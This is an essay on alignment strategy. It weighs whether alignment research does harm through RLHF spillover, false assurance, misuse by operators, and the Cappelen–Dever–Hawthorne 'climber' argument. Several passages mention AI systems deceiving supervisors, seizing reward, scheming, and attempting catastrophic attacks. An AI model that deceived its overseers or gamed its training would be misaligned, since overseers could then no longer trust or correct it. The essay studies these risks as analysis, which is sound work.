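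A small step in alignment research can be worthwhile because it can raise the chance of reaching the threshold for a pivotal act. Advocates of a ban or of augmentation evidently accept this reasoning for their own work, and they are right to. If steps that fell short of a threshold were worthless, most of their work would be too. One conversation with a senator does not produce a treaty, and the 5-point treatment would not be worth developing even as a step towards a better one.

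Critch's objections only partly apply to a ban. A treaty that many governments negotiate and enforce at home is a process in his sense, and it does not require an AI company to plan an attack on its competitors. But the indefinite moratorium that Yudkowsky called for in *TIME* was to have "actual teeth", and the questions he put to Critch also apply to it. Somebody would have to monitor the large computing centres, and somebody would have to decide what to do about a country that refused to take part.

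If the augmented people are supposed to solve alignment, they threaten nobody, but they also don't stop anybody from building dangerous AI. Augmentation is then pivotal only in Arbital's wide sense, and a ban or something else has to give the researchers time to finish. In Arbital's own example, a limited AI provides the time by uploading fifty researchers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do a century of work in less than four days. But that AI can build and operate nanotechnology, so somebody would first have to align a very dangerous system.

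In the comments under Critch's sequel, Bensinger proposed using uploads for more than research. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would keep track of AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property than burning every GPU, but an institution that planned it would be planning to police its rivals without their consent, which would probably provoke the fear and racing that Critch describes.

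A ban agreed by governments would also lower the level of alignment that step 3 requires. That level is so high because the AI has to defeat everyone else's attempts to build a lethal one. If a treaty had already stopped those attempts, the first superintelligence would still have to be safe when someone switched it on, but it would not have to burn any GPUs. Researchers could spend decades choosing the least dangerous system worth building, and even a very weak and safe AI would be of some use to them, since nobody would be about to destroy the world six months later.

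## Can alignment research make the danger worse?

Decades of preparation under a treaty would help only if it did no harm of its own. Alignment research could do harm in at least three ways. It could help companies build more powerful or more marketable AI (capability spillover). It could lead people to build or release a system by giving them more confidence in its safety than the evidence justifies (false assurance). Or it could succeed, and put a very powerful, obedient AI in the hands of people who would use it badly.

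### Did RLHF speed up AI?

The usual example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers did much to develop and that AI companies then used in their products. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then practises, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

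1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. People therefore don't have to write down what a good answer is, as long as they recognise one.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he never expected the simple version to be enough, because people are bad at judging the consequences of what an AI does and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails and build better methods on top of it. Several of the methods he hoped for,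 such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, commented under Christiano's post that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the product would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

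The two men disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives roughly three to ten weeks.

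Suppose that each extra year before superintelligence raises the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points. Losing four weeks would then lower that chance by about 0.15 of a point, and losing ten weeks would lower it by about 0.4. That loss matters, but a method that gave researchers a basis for the next ten years of alignment work could plausibly make up for it. The four- and ten-week estimates are guesses by two interested parties, and nobody can test them by observing what would have happened without ChatGPT. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and an average in weeks doesn't show that possibility.

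It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to RLHF. Some evidence comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening its users. A commenter thought Sydney had been trained with the next best method after RLHF, and called it economically unviable. If so, RLHF was what made the chatbots commercially viable. But the commenter was an outsider guessing at how Sydney was trained, and a rushed release could also explain much of its behavior.

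Christiano thinks somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* includes his comment that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, led the team behind ChatGPT and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also had safety motives, and might have dropped the work if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have done it, and did harm if they would not. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that one has to weigh a harm against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall.

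Christiano is right about this, but it limits his own defence. If a rival would have published the same method a year later, his work brought both commercial use and alignment research forward by a year. He cannot discount the harm because someone else would have caused it and still count the benefit in full. Habryka complained that people working on RLHF had done roughly that when they told him the work was unlikely to matter commercially and unlikely to happen without them.

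Christiano argues more generally that spillover is small. Alignment researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and each person added to a crowded field contributes less. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will oppose new ones. He expects some of the delay would be lost later, when people suddenly realised what AI could do and raised spending from a lower base. A commenter replied that it would be better if people then decided together not to rush. That is true, but someone who withholds a method has no control over that decision.

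Even if the added danger is small on average, some experiments may add more. Christiano recommends building examples of dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, such as an AI that behaves well until it can seize its reward. One commenter objected that the more closely such an AI resembled a lethal one, the more its builders would have to learn about making lethal AI. This objection is strongest for experiments that need an AI with new abilities, and hardly applies when researchers train a fault into a model that companies already sell.

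### Do safety scores measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined how much progress on safety overlaps with progress on capabilities. They collected many language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each of a range of safety tests, and measured the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

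Many popular safety tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, ranked the models in much the same order as general ability. Scores on some tests of social bias showed little relation to ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to score as less safe because they know more about everything. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety, and urged researchers to work on the kinds of safety that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

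This is weaker evidence of spillover than it may look. Cleverer models could score better on a truthfulness test even if research on truthfulness doesn't make models cleverer. The better scores may only mean that the next model would have improved without the research, which would make the research unnecessary but not harmful.

Later results suggest that as models start to act on their own, greater capability less often brings better alignment. When Chen's agents reduced faults such as deception, the improvement was not simply a by-product of greater capability. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but also more deceptive. If this pattern continues, less alignment research will be redundant in the way Ren and colleagues described. However, a company may need to fix such faults before it can sell the more capable model.

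### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai turns that last possibility into a general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow, or in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI without noticing it. Solving legible problems removes their reason to wait. Like capabilities research, it brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai says he saw this clearly only when he tried to work out why he felt bad on hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

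Dai's examples of problems visible to most companies include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want humanity to go extinct. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will not see why they matter. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

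Suppose leaders will release a very powerful AI once researchers have solved the visible problems, which will take ten years. Suppose also that researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving the hidden problems. There is then about a 40% chance that they solve the hidden problems before the release. If extra work on the visible problems gets them solved in seven years, that chance falls to about 30%. The extra work does harm in this example even though it is sound and nobody has exaggerated anything.

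Commenters on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a March 2012 post on AI strategy, had already noticed a version of this problem. One hoped to steer developers towards "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Another objected that teaching developers to handle safety by following guidelines for oracles might leave them worse off than teaching them nothing, because the guidelines would only seem to solve the problem. The first commenter said that, in their experience, getting developers to admit that there might be a safety problem was over 90% of the difficulty.

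Most of the criticism of Dai's post was about whether leaders would actually wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe, because their competitors would. Dai replied that his argument then applies only to problems that are likely to hold up a release. With that limit the argument still holds, but it covers fewer problems, and researchers have to guess which ones.

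The example above can show how much depends on this. If leaders wait for solutions, extra work on the visible problems costs ten percentage points. If they do not wait, the AI comes out on the same day either way, and the extra work can only make it safer, say by five points. Let *h* be the probability that they wait. The work does more harm than good only if

10*h* > 5(1 − *h*),

that is, if *h* is more than one third. Someone who thinks that the companies will press ahead regardless, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, therefore has little reason to fear this kind of false assurance.

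Since Dai wrote his post, OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults found in its own tests. This is a better example for his argument than any he gave, and it shows that a leading company sometimes does wait. If OpenAI's researchers fix those faults, the company will presumably release that model or a similar one, even if it has other faults. But holding back one product is much less than halting development until the field has solved a problem.

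Other commenters thought that Dai had lumped together visible problems that are quite different. One argued that if Carlsmith declined to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its models should behave, the document would be worse, but the company would probably not be delayed by even a day. The same commenter thought that the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes visible, because researchers can then produce it in experiments and test their solutions. Another pointed out that research on visible problems can also increase caution, because policymakers have more reason to hold back if researchers keep breaking every defence against misuse.

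One commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should not make a plain improvement because others will respond to it badly, and suggested that it might be better to work on the bad response. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does no damage until someone releases it too early or fails to guard it. That is a fair point about consistency, but greater capability adds to the danger whenever anyone is careless, while fixing a visible fault adds to it only where that fault was holding somebody back.

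Christiano's defence of RLHF replies to an older form of the worry, that RLHF covers up problems and keeps people from finding deeper solutions. He thinks this assumes too much good sense from companies, which without RLHF would patch a superficial fault in some cruder way or invent RLHF then. Researchers can also still study models without RLHF, and he says that it makes realistic cases of an AI misleading its supervisors easier to produce. Dai's post summarises Christiano's view in terms of hidden and visible problems, saying that some hidden problems can be solved only by people who have first solved more visible ones. Dai then asks whether there are problems that are even more hidden and would be safer and more valuable to work on.

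One commenter was more pessimistic about RLHF and thought that methods for fixing visible problems often make hidden ones worse. A model trained to please its judges may learn to mislead them when they cannot check what it does. The anti-scheming experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research left the same doubt. This concern does not depend on leaders waiting for anything, so the objection about xAI does not apply to it. It is a reason to test models in ways that their training did not reward.

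Dai's argument does not support a general moratorium, and he does not use it to call for one. He thinks making hidden problems visible is more important than solving either hidden or visible ones. Exposing a hidden problem would be almost as good as solving it, in his view, because leaders would then wait for a solution. A moratorium would stop this work too. It might also keep cautious leaders waiting by leaving the visible problems unsolved, but that would be an indirect ban on development. Anyone who could persuade governments to stop companies from fixing their products could more sensibly ask for a direct ban.

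### What if the wrong people succeed?

Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its operators want, whether or not what they want is good. People want incompatible things, and they now settle their conflicts through elections, courts, bargaining and sometimes violence. These methods work partly because nobody has overwhelming power and people who make a moral mistake usually meet resistance before they can impose it on everyone. A superintelligence that faithfully served one government or company could remove that resistance. Even operators who were not especially wicked could do enormous damage through a small error in their idea of a good world if nobody could stop them.

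Soares and Yudkowsky discuss whose values a superintelligence should be aligned to in *Aligned to whom?*, a page of the supplement to their book. They call the question moot for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI a particular goal, and whoever builds a superintelligence will not control it. They also think the question is dangerous, since people who see superintelligence as a prize will race to win it. Governments can agree on a ban without agreeing about values. If people ever learn to aim a superintelligence, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest aiming it at "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what all living humans would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were.

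Their answer that the question is moot holds only as long as alignment research fails, and it weakens as the research succeeds. This makes it awkward to argue for a moratorium by citing both the danger from operators and the claim that unaided humans cannot align a superintelligence. If the research is hopeless, it will never give anyone an obedient superintelligence. A person who is unsure can worry about both, but the more likely one outcome is, the less likely the other can be. In a middle case, researchers learn to make fairly powerful systems obey but never learn to align a superintelligence. Such systems could still help a ruler watch and police a population without relying on officials who might refuse.

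How bad the operators would have to be depends on the alternative. Suppose first that somebody will build a superintelligence anyway, and that an unaligned one would kill everyone. Score extinction as 0, a good future as 1, and a future under bad operators as *v*. If *g* is the chance that the operators use their power well, then research that turns an unaligned superintelligence into an obedient one is worth

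*g* + (1 − *g*)*v*.

If *g* is 50%, the research does harm only if *v* is below −1, meaning that a world run by bad operators would be worse than extinction by more than a good future would be better than it. If *g* is only 10%, the research does harm if *v* is below about −0.11. So the argument works only if the operators are very likely to be bad, or if the world they would make is far worse than extinction.

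Some people fear worlds like that. Under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one commenter argued that an AI with almost the right values would keep people alive and could make them miserable forever, while an indifferent AI would merely kill them. Others replied that an indifferent AI could also cause great suffering, for example in a war with another civilisation or by creating further AIs that can suffer. One thought that even a flawed paradise sounded much better than extinction. The commenter also asked how anyone could trust a small team with power over the whole future, and someone replied that this was an open problem. Nobody in the thread had evidence about how often near misses would be that bad, so *v* is still unknown.

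The argument is stronger if people would otherwise hold off, because the alternative to an obedient superintelligence is then a longer wait rather than extinction. If *g* is 50% and *v* is 0, building the superintelligence is worth 0.5 on the same scale. If waiting is worth 0.6, a successful alignment method does harm by tempting people to build too soon. Dai sees this danger in MIRI's campaign, which he thinks focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone then announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though every other problem would remain.

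The natural remedy is to decide in advance who may operate such a system, who can overrule them, and what must happen before anyone switches it on. This is governance, and it does not become easier if technical researchers stop work. People also need to work on values, including how an AI should act when its operators are wrong or disagree. One of Dai's readers suggested postponing most of this by building an AI that people can correct later. But someone would still have to decide when and how to correct it, and that could be a frightened public or the same operators people were worried about.

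The argument also does not clearly favour waiting for augmented humans, because they would be operators too. Greater intelligence might help them find mistakes in their moral views, or it might only help them get what they already wanted.

### Three per cent or five per cent

Several of these worries had already come up together in a dispute on LessWrong in 2011 and 2012. Dai suggested that people should not research Friendly AI, the usual name there for a superintelligence with good aims. He argued that unenhanced humans had only a tiny chance of succeeding. Openly encouraging them to try would also make it more likely that someone built an unfriendly AI before uploading or some other form of augmentation had produced people with a better chance. Under his proposal, people could still work toward a good outcome through those other routes.

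Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, granted that research on Friendly AI might raise the danger within any given number of years, but he thought it lowered the risk of never solving the problem. He remembered estimating that risk at something like 95% if people did the research before uploading and 97% if they did not.

Nesov's estimates put the chance of success at 5% with research and 3% without, so research makes success two thirds more likely, even though the two options look almost equally hopeless when expressed as a 95% and a 97% chance of failure. He was estimating the eventual outcome, so his figures already include any disasters that research would hasten, and anyone who accepts them has no reason to subtract that harm again.

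Nesov's two figures are much harder to justify. He offered them as rough recollections, and nobody can estimate such things to within two percentage points. If he was too pessimistic about humanity in general, both figures could be wrong and research could still be the better choice. But he may also have misjudged the difference between them, which depends on how much research helps unfriendly AI.

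Dai and Nesov disagreed mostly about what would happen after uploading. Nesov conceded that if a first attempt by unenhanced humans had a tiny chance of success and a second attempt by their successors had a decent one, people should sacrifice the first to protect the second. But he thought the second attempt had a tiny chance too, because the danger from unfriendly AI would keep growing in the meantime.

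The inequality for a research moratorium shows how much this matters. Suppose *w*, the chance that waiting works without research, is Nesov's 3%, and research has a 2% chance of rescuing the situation if waiting fails. If research doesn't make waiting less likely to work, the total chance of success is about 5%, as Nesov said. A moratorium would be better only if research cut the 3% to about 1%. But if waiting had a 50% chance of working, research would only have to cut that to just under 49%. Dai's suggestion was therefore reasonable for someone with high hopes for the successors, and Nesov's answer for someone without them.

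A third participant called for a temporary, voluntary moratorium, telling Nesov to halt all research until he had reached agreement with Dai and others who had reservations. The participant admitted that this advice came from a strong emotional reaction. Dai has since become more selective. In 2025 he still thought humanity should not yet attempt the transition to advanced AI, but he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, provided they chose the hidden problems.

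### Which research does the harm?

Capability spillover is mainly a risk when research makes current models more useful to customers, as RLHF does, or when experiments require models with new abilities. The risk is much smaller for theoretical work with no commercial use and for tests that only detect faults. Such tests can help a company fix its product, but they can also give it a reason not to release one.

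False assurance comes from solving, or seeming to solve, the problems that are holding back a release. Research reduces false assurance when it uncovers hidden problems or shows that a trusted safety method fails. Interpretability could reduce or increase it, because a tool that finds a hidden aim in one model may lead people to trust the next model when the tool finds nothing.

Methods for making powerful AI obey are dangerous in the hands of unfit operators, even when the methods are purely theoretical and carry little risk of spillover. Research on what an AI should value, or on how it should treat people who did not build it, does not carry this danger unless a government or company uses the results to give its own wishes more force.

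All three objections apply to RLHF, because it makes models more marketable, removes visible faults and trains models to please whoever runs the training. Hardly any of them apply to a study that shows how RLHF fails. Both count as alignment research, so a halt to the whole field would also stop the search for the hidden problems that Dai fears.

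## Would safer AI only make the eventual failure worse?

The harms described so far come from companies that sell the results of alignment research, trust them too much, or put them to bad use. In *AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety work can be harmful even when it does what its makers intend, because it postpones an inevitable failure until AI is more powerful. They grant that AI threatens humanity's existence, and conclude that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are "not merely pointless or useless, but actively dangerous". They offer this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

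### The climber and the chalk

You are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls later, from higher up, she may die. You should therefore not give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

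1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse:** if you expect AI to have more power at the time of its first failure, you should expect a worse outcome overall.
3. **Comparison:** you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety than if you don't.
4. **Common Decency:** if you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

The argument assumes that AI will fail at some point (Certain Failure). It then claims that a safety measure raises the expected power of AI at its first failure (Comparison), that this makes the expected state of the world worse (Getting Worse), and that you therefore should not provide the measure (Common Decency). A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though the philosophers think some other definitions would also work.

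They call this the non-deterministic version because only the failure has to be certain. If there are spikes and pillows on the ground, a high fall can do less damage than a low one. The argument requires only that, on average, chalk leads to higher falls and higher falls are worse.

This argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous, and locking a door doesn't create more powerful burglars. Chalk is different because the climber uses it to go higher. Similarly, a company whose AI seems to be under control may go on to build a stronger one.

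### How certain does failure have to be?

Suppose that a fall without chalk does 10 units of damage and a fall with chalk does 100. If the climber will fall either way, the chalk makes things ten times worse. But if it cuts her chance of ever falling to 5%, the expected damage is only 5, and you should give it to her. More generally, suppose that without a safety measure an early failure is certain and does damage *L*. With the measure, there is a probability *f* of a later failure that does damage *H*. The measure is harmful only if

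*f* × *H* > *L*.

In the example, this means *f* must be above 10%. If failure is certain, *f* is 1, and any increase in the damage makes the measure harmful.

The same formula shows why the argument is not easy to dismiss. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one all eight billion, the measure is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of the later failure below 1 in 800,000. Hardly anyone would promise that for any alignment method. However, the comparison assumes that the early failure would prevent any larger one.

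The reply that denies Certain Failure is the one Cappelen and colleagues call Optimism. They say that it isn't enough to make disasters rarer, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Safety must improve faster than danger grows, and if there is no limit to the damage AI could do, safety must come arbitrarily close to perfect. They see three obstacles:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safety measure depends somewhere on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device that cuts the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.
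- **The Perfection Barrier:** precision gets harder and harder. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, whereas doing damage takes no precision.
- **Equilibrium Fluctuation:** people might use more powerful AI to improve safety, but if safety and danger are evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. Superman may usually be stronger than Lex Luthor, but if both keep getting stronger, Luthor needs only one good spell, and the later it comes the more damage he does.

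These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they make failure certain only under further conditions. In the case of Bottlenecking, any constant annual risk leads to failure eventually, but that can take a very long time. At 1% a year, the chance of a failure within a century is about 63%. At 0.01% a year, it is about 1%. If the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19%. A limit on reliability rules out endless halving, but Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate that limit.

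It also matters whether safeguards fail together. Five safeguards that each fail 20% of the time will all fail at once about 0.03% of the time if their failures are independent, and 20% of the time if they share the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that some conditions under which alignment techniques fail may be common to many of them. Bottlenecking is a much stronger objection to safeguards that share a weakness, but identifying those safeguards requires safety research.

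A standard result in probability shows what Equilibrium Fluctuation requires. Suppose that safety starts five steps ahead of danger, and that each year its lead grows or shrinks by one step. If both are equally likely, the lead is certain to disappear sooner or later. If it grows in 60% of years, the chance that it ever disappears is

(0.4 / 0.6)⁵ ≈ 13%.

So an even match does lead to disaster, but a steady advantage for safety can prevent it. Nobody has shown that safety has such an advantage. Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models have risen slightly, which suggests that safety doesn't currently have one, at least at that company.

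Two of the three philosophers have published estimates that are far from certain doom. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive: AI progress stalls for scientific reasons, humanity bans it, powerful AI has no reason to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable any AI that does. To get the probability of destruction, they multiply together the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives them chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% respectively should put the probability of destruction at

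0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

Their sample figures run from 0.01% for a strong optimist to about 81% at the top of one pessimist's range. These figures don't contradict Certain Failure, because an accident that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than the destruction of humanity. But the climber argument has a problem under either meaning of "failure". If failure means the destruction of humanity, these estimates don't support Certain Failure. If it means 10,000 deaths, it may well be nearly certain over a few centuries, but humanity will survive it, and how bad the world becomes will depend mostly on what people do next.

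The claim that alignment will almost certainly fail is easier to defend over a long period. Rory Svarc argued that the case against alignment in *AI Survival Stories* was too weak. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they were considering the possibility of an alignment failure over thousands of years. But even if a failure is almost certain within several thousand years, that is a poor reason to refuse a measure that prevents one this decade.

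The risk of misuse could also support Certain Failure. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress in alignment probably increases the danger overall, because it makes AI easier for malicious actors to control. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* gives reasons to doubt this. If Yum is right, even perfect alignment would not rule out failure, since an AI that faithfully obeys a terrorist can also kill 10,000 people. That would make failure more likely but not certain, and access controls might prevent it where alignment could not.

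### After the first fall

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holism" for replies that look beyond the first failure. One such reply is that people learn from failures, and learn more from bad ones. A climber may rethink her methods after a broken ankle but not after a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb.

Another possibility is that AI does enough good before a final catastrophe to outweigh it. The philosophers consider counting on this a dangerous gamble, because an AI able to cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

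The most instructive reply involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Obviously you should save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree, and accept that the size of the first disaster is a bad guide to the total harm in this case. They doubt that AI is like this, because a final catastrophe is not inevitable and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

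That answer makes their argument depend on how people react to an early disaster, which protects humanity only if it makes them stop, or at least become much more careful. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but an AI company that has an accident still has its chips, staff and methods, and can carry on from about where it stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept planning to release a more capable model until tests revealed new faults in it. Holding off on alignment research therefore does not keep AI at a stage where its failures do little harm.

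*AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which safer AI makes the eventual failure worse. In 2030, an AI tries to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

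Suppose the accident would lead to a lasting ban with probability *k*, and that without a ban, the safety work reduces the chance of a final catastrophe by a fraction *a*. If that chance would otherwise be *f*, it becomes (1 − *k*)*f* if people let the accident happen and (1 − *a*)*f* if they do the safety work. The safety work is therefore better whenever *a* is greater than *k*, even ignoring the victims of the accident. For instance, if *f* is 30%, an accident with a 10% chance of producing a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, while research that makes a later catastrophe 20% less likely lowers it to 24%.

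In the story of the city, *a* is zero because the later AI gets past the technology. The philosophers' argument is then disturbingly strong, since even a 1% chance that losing the city would save eight billion people equals 80 million lives saved on average. But a technology that is useless against every later system is a special case, and much alignment research aims at methods that will still work on stronger systems.

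Nobody has a good estimate of *k* either. *AI Survival Stories* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which injured nobody but made it much harder to build reactors. It also points out that cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to make any accident or near-accident more likely to lead to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let cities burn, and they allow that a near-accident might be enough. If so, the developers in the story should save the city and then publish the evidence of what their AI tried to do. This might produce a ban without any deaths, but someone would first need a way to detect and prove the AI's plan, and alignment researchers are trying to develop one.

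### Cushions and handles

The remaining reply in the paper on the climber is mitigation, which accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the obstacles to preventing failure also apply to mitigation. Damage can also be harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing a rock into a pond, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine control, and deaths can't be undone at all.

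They add that mitigation could make matters worse by making the time of failure less predictable. To see why, suppose that the damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage rises to

(25 + 225) / 2 = 125.

This holds only while damage keeps growing that steeply. If the worst possible damage is 100, the average falls to 62.5, and the uncertainty is an improvement.

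They also concede that climbing could be a great idea if the rock had handles. The climber would get higher, but she would also have something to grab on the way down, so the fall might do less damage even though it would be longer.

A good deal of alignment research can reduce the harm an AI does when other safeguards fail. If a company's only protection is a filter that blocks harmful actions, nothing restrains an AI with bad aims once the filter fails. If training has given the AI better aims, or taught it to stop when its instructions conflict, the same failure does less harm. The few agents that tried to restrain others during the Hugging Face attack did not prevent it, but they illustrate how an AI's own values can limit damage after other safeguards have failed. Getting Worse may be false for this kind of research, since a more powerful AI with better aims can do less harm than a weaker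 one with worse aims.

### How far is there to fall?

Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further cannot make the fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues admit this in a footnote, and say that if the damage from AI also has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough that a failure might do that much damage. They are not sure that there is a maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people for eternity instead of killing them.

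For anyone who thinks extinction is about the worst possible outcome, the footnote makes a large difference. Suppose an AI able to kill everyone already exists and is certain to do so, in 10 years without a safety measure and in 30 years with it. The final damage is the same, but the delay gives about eight billion people another 20 years each, or 160 billion years of life, and gives researchers two more decades to discover that the failure was avoidable after all. *AI Survival Stories* similarly says in a footnote that if humanity is doomed whatever happens, we should want the end to come later rather than sooner.

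In the paper on the climber, the philosophers object that safer AI might hasten the eventual failure, because an AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress. This is a form of capability spillover, and whether it happens is an empirical question that the climber case cannot settle.

If the harm from an AI failure has a maximum, the argument applies to safety work that helps AI develop from a level at which its failures are survivable to one at which they are not. Work that makes today's products dependable enough to fund much stronger ones may fit that description. Research on aligning a superintelligence mostly does not, because its results matter once AI is already powerful enough to kill everyone. The argument is therefore weakest against the research that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not be attempting. It could still apply to that research if the results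 gave people false assurance and tempted them to build AI whose failure would not be survivable. Someone who fears fates worse than extinction can also deny that there is a maximum.

### Refusing chalk or stopping the climb

The story of the climber offers only two options, giving her chalk or refusing it, but it would be more sensible to get her down. At four feet this should do her almost no harm, whereas refusing the chalk leaves her to fall and break some bones. The argument's premises also support halting AI development, since that would keep AI weaker at its first failure than it would otherwise be, and might prevent the failure altogether.

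One commenter in a LessWrong thread on the paper, who had only skimmed it, complained that it overlooks the main safety measure people are arguing for, which is to pause or halt. The commenter added that the comparison with chalk fits Yudkowsky's proposals very badly. This is a fair criticism of how the paper describes AI safety, although Cappelen and colleagues do consider restrictions on development in their conclusion. They list three things governments might do, depending on how seriously governments take the argument, without choosing among them: ban certain kinds of AI research, restrict hardware, or redirect effort away from certain kinds of safety work.

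The argument supports limits on hardware or on more powerful AI much better than it supports a halt to alignment research, because such limits directly restrict how powerful AI becomes. If nobody may build a more powerful AI, alignment research cannot make AI more powerful at its first failure, and Comparison is false. Comparison could become true again if the research results persuaded governments to lift the ban too early, but governments can control that decision without stopping the research. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related danger, the "dangerous valley problem", and suggests licences, with regulators able to block any deployment that carries more risk than society is willing to accept.

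If nobody can stop the climber, withholding chalk helps only when she needs it to go higher. Another commenter in the thread thought the argument was excellent and worried that it applied to their own alignment methods, but observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising method. If so, AI will reach the point where failure is catastrophic with or without alignment research, and the research is worth doing if it offers any chance of preventing that failure.

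## What would a moratorium cover, and what would it cost?

A government that still wanted to stop alignment research would have to specify which work to stop, which is difficult because alignment researchers use many of the same methods as the engineers who make AI more capable. A rule based on the purpose of research would be easy to write, but companies could evade it. If the law forbade training AI to pursue its designers' aims, a company could call such training product development and carry on, while a university group doing the same training to study deception would have to stop. A rule based on the effects of research would better target what people fear, but researchers often don't know what effect a result will have until they have the result.

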